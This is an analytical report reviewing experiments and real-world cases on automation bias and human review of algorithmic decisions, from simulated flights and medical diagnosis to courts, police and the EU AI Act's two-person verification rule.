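Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for dangerous readings. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges were always right.

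The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them showed the error.

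*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, states that the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can rely too much on a machine even while they underrate it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The paper's abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. The aid alone would have been right on 88 events. The students who used it corrected between five and six of its twelve errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so they added almost nothing to its accuracy.

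Professional pilots made commission errors too. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, a display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

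### A diagnostic AI that stops working

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested whether medical professionals would notice an AI getting worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

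The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. All the advice on the last ten was wrong, so they rejected 58% of it, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They also did better than the AI alone on the second and third sets. A hospital whose AI had broken down would therefore be better off with these reviewers than with nobody checking.

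Participants would have done better without the AI. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly as the AI got worse. From the second set of sounds onwards, accuracy with the AI was lower than this unaided accuracy. The AI gave only wrong answers on the last ten sounds, so some participants must have changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing its advice.

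Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned declining reliability in their first comments after the experiment. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it become less reliable.

Classifying the sound before seeing the advice did not improve accuracy overall. Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing, and it is meant to help by making people think about a case before the machine can influence them. On the last ten sounds, participants who classified first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This casts doubt on whether oversight can be fixed by having reviewers read the file and form a view before they see the score.

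One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. By the third set, they were less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may reasonably conclude that the mistakes are their own. This explanation would not apply to DWP's fraud reviewers, who never see the risk score.

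The experiment has several weaknesses. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Participants heard isolated recordings and could not examine a patient or consult other clinical information. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later results. Nobody can separate the effect of the wrong advice on the last ten sounds from that of the mismatched pictures. A real malfunction would probably be less drastic than ten wrong answers in a row, which might make it less harmful but also harder to notice.

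### How far experience protects people

An earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images, and a supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

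| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. But the table does not show how well they would have done without suggestions, so part of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones helping them. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

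*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working alone but only 23% with the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way, so the false alarms did not seem to sway them. Each group's figures are based on only 30 readings.

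These results support the requirement in many laws that reviewers be competent, at least as a protection against commission errors. The evidence on omission errors is less encouraging. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, according to eye tracking, they looked at these cases less often and for less time, apparently because the software had not flagged the cancers. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also found complacency in both novices and experts,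 and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the cases.

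Doctors with the genuine recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. If these scores average all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice as large as the overall gap. Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial shows that the course was not enough to prevent the gap in scores, but it had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none or whether the course helped.

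A Spanish experiment shows why agreement with wrong advice is a poor measure of deference on its own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI produced possible diagnoses in every consultation, displaying them during the conversation in some and hiding them from the doctor in the others.

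When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion ranked the same wrong diagnosis first in 56% of consultations. Doctors who did not see the suggestion did so in 39%, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead doctors too. The 56% alone therefore greatly overstates the AI's influence. The 17-percentage-point difference suggests some deference, but it was not statistically significant.

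The AI also helped doctors, who listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the system.

### Doctors who saw the results

In these experiments, a doctor who followed wrong advice did not see what happened to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors this feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients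 and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

The doctors gave the treatment to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 70 for the first group and 51 for the second.

Following the labels also made them look right. With those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the treatment. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Recruiters face a similar problem, since they see only how the applicants they accepted turn out.

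This can't be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the treatment was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The recovery rates no longer favored either label, yet the doctors still rated the treatment at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Vinas and colleagues concede that it may be sensible to defer to a classification when you know nothing about the disease, as doctors often do with established protocols. But this justifies following the labels at first better than it justifies the ratings after 60 patients. The experiments also had no comparison group with labels from a human, so they don't show that the doctors deferred *because* the labels came from an AI. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without presenting the classification as the work of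 an AI.

### Discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI advice. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The professionals' own biases also affected their choices, so replacing the discriminatory AI with a fair one would not have removed discrimination completely.

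Reviewers might also make discrimination worse through selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched stereotypes about a group. Even if a system's errors are evenly spread, a reviewer who does this can make the process discriminatory by correcting its mistakes about some people but not others.

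The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may never have been as prone to selective adherence as the public, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke. The evidence that officials adhere selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that professionals follow discriminatory advice.

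Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also compared predictions from an algorithm with the same predictions from a human expert, and found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. Sánchez describes a similar result with physicians. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary tendency to take advice. If so, warning reviewers specifically about machines may not address the cause. Deference to wrong advice is still a more serious problem with software, because one faulty system can advise every official in an agency.

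### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

In Schlicker and colleagues' study, the AI was right about nine of the first ten heart sounds, but participants got an average of only 8.1 right. They must have rejected between one in ten of the AI's correct answers, if none of them caught its one error, and about one in five, if all of them did. The same people later accepted much of the advice from an AI that was always wrong. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so it would be misleading to describe them as either too trusting or too suspicious.

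Something similar may have happened in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

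The widest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall appeared when people made decisions, while results were more favorable when they created something, such as text. When the person was better than the AI, the two together tended to beat either alone. When the AI was better, they tended to do worse than the AI alone.

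Staff who check software that decides better than they do, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised, typically make its decisions less accurate. But this is an average over very different tasks, so it can't predict how any particular reviewer will do.

Sánchez's later review reaches a more favorable conclusion about some tasks. Its strongest example is a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of having two radiologists read each image. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial took place in a real screening program, so it deserves more weight as evidence about practice than an experiment with planted errors. But it compared the combined performance of radiologists and AI with ordinary practice and did not measure how many of the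 AI's errors the radiologists caught.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a marked region, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the diagnostic work. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, AI would help less with many of the decisions that oversight laws cover, because its output is hard to check. For example, an official checking a fraud score has to investigate the claim.

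## How reviewers behave in courts, agencies and companies

Among reviewers doing their actual jobs, some clerks overrode a system in fewer than 1% of cases, while some judges ignored one entirely. These override rates mean little without some evidence of how good each system was, because agreement alone doesn't prove that a reviewer deferred to the system.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups. It calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, some of which a clerk collected by interviewing the person and matching their answers to a fixed list. About two thirds of people were in the group that could apply for the most help. Around 30% were in a group for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little.

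Clerks could reject the computer's result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions.

Clerks accepted about 99% of the profiling tool's results, and the tool's quality can hardly explain why. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to results. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

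According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. These pressures seem to have been a bigger problem than automation bias, and clerks may well have been approving, without scrutiny, results they did not trust.

The override rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it but sometimes quietly worked around it. These workarounds may help the person at the desk, but they are recorded as agreement, so the ministry doesn't learn about the algorithm's mistakes. *How context matters* (2025), an article on the same system, argues that research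 on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies and organisations they work under.

Other institutions eventually acted where the clerks had not. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish the tool by the end of 2019. By then, unemployed people had spent about five years unable to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a human intervene.

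### Prisons and police in Spain

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview the prisoner and enter up to 43 risk factors, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff, called validators, then decide whether to accept the rating. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. His estimate, given in an interview, is weaker evidence than a published count.

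The software makes too many errors for its accuracy to explain why validators agree with it so often. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the full version had rated as high risk only 19% of those who went on to reoffend, along with 6% of those who did not. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, put the reoffending rate at 39% across about 17,500 releases. At that rate, 390 of every 1,000 people released would reoffend, and the software would have failed to rate about 317 of them as high risk. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings could have corrected at most 50 of these errors.

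However, a careful validator could not simply have spotted these mistakes, because nobody knows at the time of the assessment who will reoffend. According to the audit, the cut-off for "high" keeps false alarms down but leads to more misses. A validator with no better way to predict reoffending has little reason to depart from the rating. The validators' colleagues also supply the answers that go into the score, so the staff's view of a prisoner has already influenced it. For both reasons, validators would often agree with the rating even if they were not deferring to it.

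Overrides in Catalonia do not always have the effect staff intended. Singh and Castillo mention reports of several cases in which the evaluation team lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole. The judge may also see the original score, because RisCanvi's conclusions are part of the file a judge typically receives (Euronews, 2024).

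An agreement rate also covers only the assessments that staff carry out. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025).

Police in most of Spain use another tool, VioGén, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The rating largely determines how much protection a woman gets. Higher ratings bring patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, while lower ones bring mainly follow-up calls, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers may change the rating, but *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that they keep it in 95% of cases.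 Eticas worked from outside the system because the interior ministry had not acted on its offers of an internal audit.

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, takes the 95% as a sign that oversight has become a formality. The article also cites data published by *The New York Times*, in which VioGén had rated 55 of 247 women as at low or negligible risk before they were murdered. These figures don't establish how good the tool or the officers were. That would require knowing how many women with those ratings were never attacked again, and how many of the 55 women an officer would have rated higher without the software. Many victims hold back information from the police out of fear or because they depend on the man financially, so an officer may underestimate the danger just as the algorithm does.

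In 2025 the ministry abolished the system's "no risk" category and required officers to gather more information about the woman's circumstances. The extra information could give officers better grounds for disagreeing with the score, but Sanz Gallardo does not report how often they agree with it in the new version.

Some broader figures are less trustworthy. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) states that workers accept between 70% and 90% of algorithmic recommendations, but cites only a company, Vorlux AI, for this.

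### Health insurers accused of bulk denials

Companies rarely publish records of how their staff review decisions, so most of what is known about claim reviews at American health insurers comes from leaked documents and lawsuits. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system that flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials, often in batches. According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said that the process sped up payment for routine care that patients had already received.

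The software did simple matching and may well have applied Cigna's rules correctly in most cases. But if the figure of 1.2 seconds per case is right, the doctors did not review the cases, since nobody can read a patient's file that fast. Time per case is more informative here than the agreement rate, because it can rule out a genuine review even when nobody knows how many denials were wrong.

The accusations against UnitedHealth are harder to assess. Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut short elderly patients' care after they left hospital, and that the algorithm had an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, without finding that the allegations were true.

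The plaintiffs say that 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, patients would appeal about two of every 1,000 denials, and nobody would have checked the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may be much lower than 90%, though it could still be high enough to matter.

The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. If the report is accurate, staff would have followed the algorithm almost always, whether or not they agreed with its predictions.

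### Judges who override often

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges have far more authority than a Polish clerk, and Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that they frequently override recommendations to release people, which raises the number detained. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black.

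It is hard to tell whether overrides like these are mistakes because, when a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether they would have returned to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by comparing judges who handled similar cases but differed in how many people they released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking facts about a case.

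*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared bail decisions made with and without a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. A result from one county can't overturn the finding about the 90%, but it is evidence against any general claim that judges should simply follow the score's recommendation.

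Some overrides may look like errors because judges consider more than the risk of new crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2021) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing people convicted of felonies in Virginia. The scores influenced sentences, but there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. A researcher who counts only new crimes will call this bad judgement, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

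Judges also override scores for less respectable reasons. Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes interviews in which judges said they were wary of low scores for people accused of sexual assault or violence against a partner, partly because their own reputations were at stake. The same judges relied on scores to get through minor cases quickly, even when they doubted the scores' legitimacy. A judge can therefore defer too much to scores in some cases and dismiss them too readily in others, and an average override rate would hide both problems.

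Judges may also ignore a tool entirely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Ignoring the tool avoided automation bias, but it didn't correct the tool's errors, and the state was paying for a tool with no apparent effect.

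### Police officers and face matches in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in public places between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned the crowd, software compared the faces with a watchlist, and officers decided whether each match was good enough to justify stopping the person. Fussey and Murray, who observed six of the later trials, concluded that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the system (quoted in Green). The officers judged matches to be correct at about three times the true rate.

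The counts behind this are small. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess, and officers judged 26 of them credible. They lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified. Officers rejected the other 16 matches. If all 16 were wrong, the officers prevented more than half of the mistaken stops that the software would have caused by itself.

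These trials are of little use for judging current software, which gives officers far fewer wrong matches. The force reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Failing to question a match can also have much more serious consequences than a stop in the street. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

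### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence of useful overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. To help them decide, they see a score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, because they could work out the correct scores afterwards.

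The screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, even though nobody had told them the tool was faulty. This held even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The difference shows that they had not simply become suspicious of the tool in general.

The screener knew from the call what the caller alleged, whereas the score came from administrative records about the family. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was low, the screener had an independent reason to doubt the score.

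The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault, so it can't show how well screeners caught the mistakes of a tool that was working properly, which are probably harder to notice.

Later work suggests that the screeners also narrowed racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was nine percentage points, but would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on whether the extra investigations would have protected children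 or merely intruded on their families, which can't be determined from the gap alone. But the result is the opposite of what happened in Kentucky, so human discretion does not always make racial disparities worse.

### The conditions behind good review

The cases differ in how much time reviewers had, what they knew beyond the score, whether they could safely disagree, and whether they found out when they were wrong.

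| Reviewers | Time | Outside information | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clerks | Too little | Interview with the person | On paper, but they feared supervisors | None reported |
| Catalan validators | Unclear | Colleagues' interviews | Yes, but prosecutors may cite the old score | Irregular data on reoffending |
| Spanish police | Limited by workload | Interview with the victim, often incomplete | On paper | Unclear |
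| Cigna doctors (as reported) | About a second | None they had time to use | On paper | Occasional appeals |
| US bail judges | Often a few minutes | The hearing and the case file | Full | Only on people they release |
| London officers | Very little | Their own view of the face | Full | Quick, but on few cases |
| Allegheny screeners | Enough to consider the call | The caller's allegations | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Unclear |

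Outside information looks like the most important of the four, because it explains both the Allegheny result and the success of the best 10% of judges, but it isn't enough on its own. Polish clerks met the people they were classifying and still accepted nearly every result, because they had neither the time nor the security to act on what they knew. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had information and authority, and used them to make worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

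Those judges may have lacked feedback. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone they released was dangerous, but never finds out that someone they detained was harmless. Some Spanish prisons use a scoring table that makes this worse. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that a prisoner who has never had temporary leave scores as a higher risk for that reason. A refusal therefore makes the next refusal more likely, and the prisoner gets no chance to show that it was a mistake.

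Only seven cases, which also differ in many other ways, can't show how much each condition contributes, but they do suggest what to ask about a new case. For DWP's fraud reviewers, who judge a claim without seeing its score, the main questions would be how long they get for each claim and how they find out when they have refused an honest claimant.

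## Checking by two people

If one reviewer misses too many of a system's errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. The EU's AI Act requires this for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. The second person helps less if both make the same mistakes, or if each checks less carefully when someone else is checking too.

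### What Article 14(5) requires

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Suppose a shopping centre uses cameras to look for people it has banned for theft, and data protection law allows this. The software matches a woman at the entrance to a photo on the watchlist. Under the European Commission's published text of Article 14(5), guards may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

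The rule does not cover face recognition that unlocks a phone. On the European Commission's reading, it also does not cover a camera that detects banned fans at a stadium gate, because the fans actively step in front of the camera, so it is not "remote". A fan whom the software mistakes for someone else would therefore have less protection than the shopper, although the mistake is the same.

The Act also allows an exemption from the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, and their mistakes can be the most serious, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed. Exempt authorities would still need effective oversight under the rest of Article 14, but one person could provide it.

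The word "separately" matters most in practice, and *Recital 73* of the Act gives it a fairly loose meaning. The two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically.

Two guards at neighbouring desks could therefore satisfy the rule. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether one guard may see the other's verdict before deciding. If the second guard sees that a colleague has confirmed the match and clicks "confirm" a second later, the log will contain two verifications. A court might well decide that these were not separate, because the second guard verified nothing. But a company could use its logs to argue that it had done what the recital describes.

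### How much a second checker could add

Suppose two guards, each working alone, pass 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2), so out of 1,000 false matches, 40 would get through instead of the 200 that one guard would pass.

Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The software selects people who resemble someone on the watchlist, so a close lookalike may fool both guards, and both may be looking at the same blurred image. If *p* is the share of false matches that each guard passes and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both pass is

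*p*² + *ρ·p*(1 − *p*)

If the two guards' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both will pass a false match 4% + 0.3 × 16%, or 8.8%, of the time. Once one guard has passed a false match, the other will pass it 44% of the time instead of 20%. The second guard still catches more than half of the false matches that one guard would pass, but the share that gets past both is more than double the 4% that simple multiplication suggests.

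The calculation also assumes that each guard works as hard as one working alone. If each relaxes because a colleague is also checking, the advantage can disappear. Two independent guards do worse than one guard alone, who passes 20% of false matches, when each passes more than about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is just over 20%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they do worse when each passes more than about 36%.

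Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches, because a match is lost if either guard rejects it. If each guard wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and their errors are independent, 19% of true matches are lost.

| Checkers | False matches passed | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 20% | 10% |
| Two guards, independent mistakes | 4% | 19% |
| Two guards, correlation of 0.3 | 8.8% | 16.3% |

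Missing a few more shoplifters does a shopping centre little harm, but police searching for a kidnapped child might reasonably prefer to stop several wrong people than miss the child. This is the best argument for the exemption, but it depends on the purpose of the search and is much weaker when police are looking for people with unpaid fines.

### Why people do less when they share a task

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one for which a person is solely responsible. The standard review, Karau and Williams's *Social Loafing* (1993), argues that this happens because people work hard on a shared task only if they think their own contribution will help to produce a result they value.

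This predicts that people will loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect their partner to do well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. Two people checking the same output from an accurate system meet several of these conditions, because most outputs are right and each person can assume the other will probably catch any error.

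Social loafing also affects mental tasks. Skitka's report to NASA describes a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a screen.

Social facilitation is the opposite effect, in which the presence of other people improves performance, mostly on simple or familiar tasks. It was therefore reasonable to hope that a partner would make people more vigilant, and researchers had to test which effect was stronger.

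### Crews and solitary monitors

Skitka's team used the simulated flights from their earlier work on automation bias to compare two-person crews with people working alone. They tested 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot, who tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and also worked on 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

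Across all conditions, the pilots and solo students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. Skitka and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Automation bias and errors* that teams and individuals were equally prone to both errors.

If two people had each independently missed events at that rate, they would together have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A benefit that large should have been visible with 48 crews. However, the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and could correct an error only by getting the pilot to respond. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two people sharing a cockpit than about two people each giving a verdict, as Article 14(5) requires. It also did not record how often each person looked at the instruments, so it can't show whether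 anyone loafed.

In a 2007 study, Domeinski and colleagues in Berlin had people monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers in a simulated chemical plant. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on the raw data, while also doing two other tasks. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the system checked it less than those working alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. But the solo participants did so well that the researchers could not tell whether a pair would still do better than one person.

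In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had half of their 36 participants perform a monitoring task alone. The other half each met a partner and were told that both were responsible for the task and that only the team's performance would count. Movable walls separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while people with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two partners checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had kept up the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137.

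The gap also widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less. Nobody knows whether that decline would continue over a working day, which is ten times as long.

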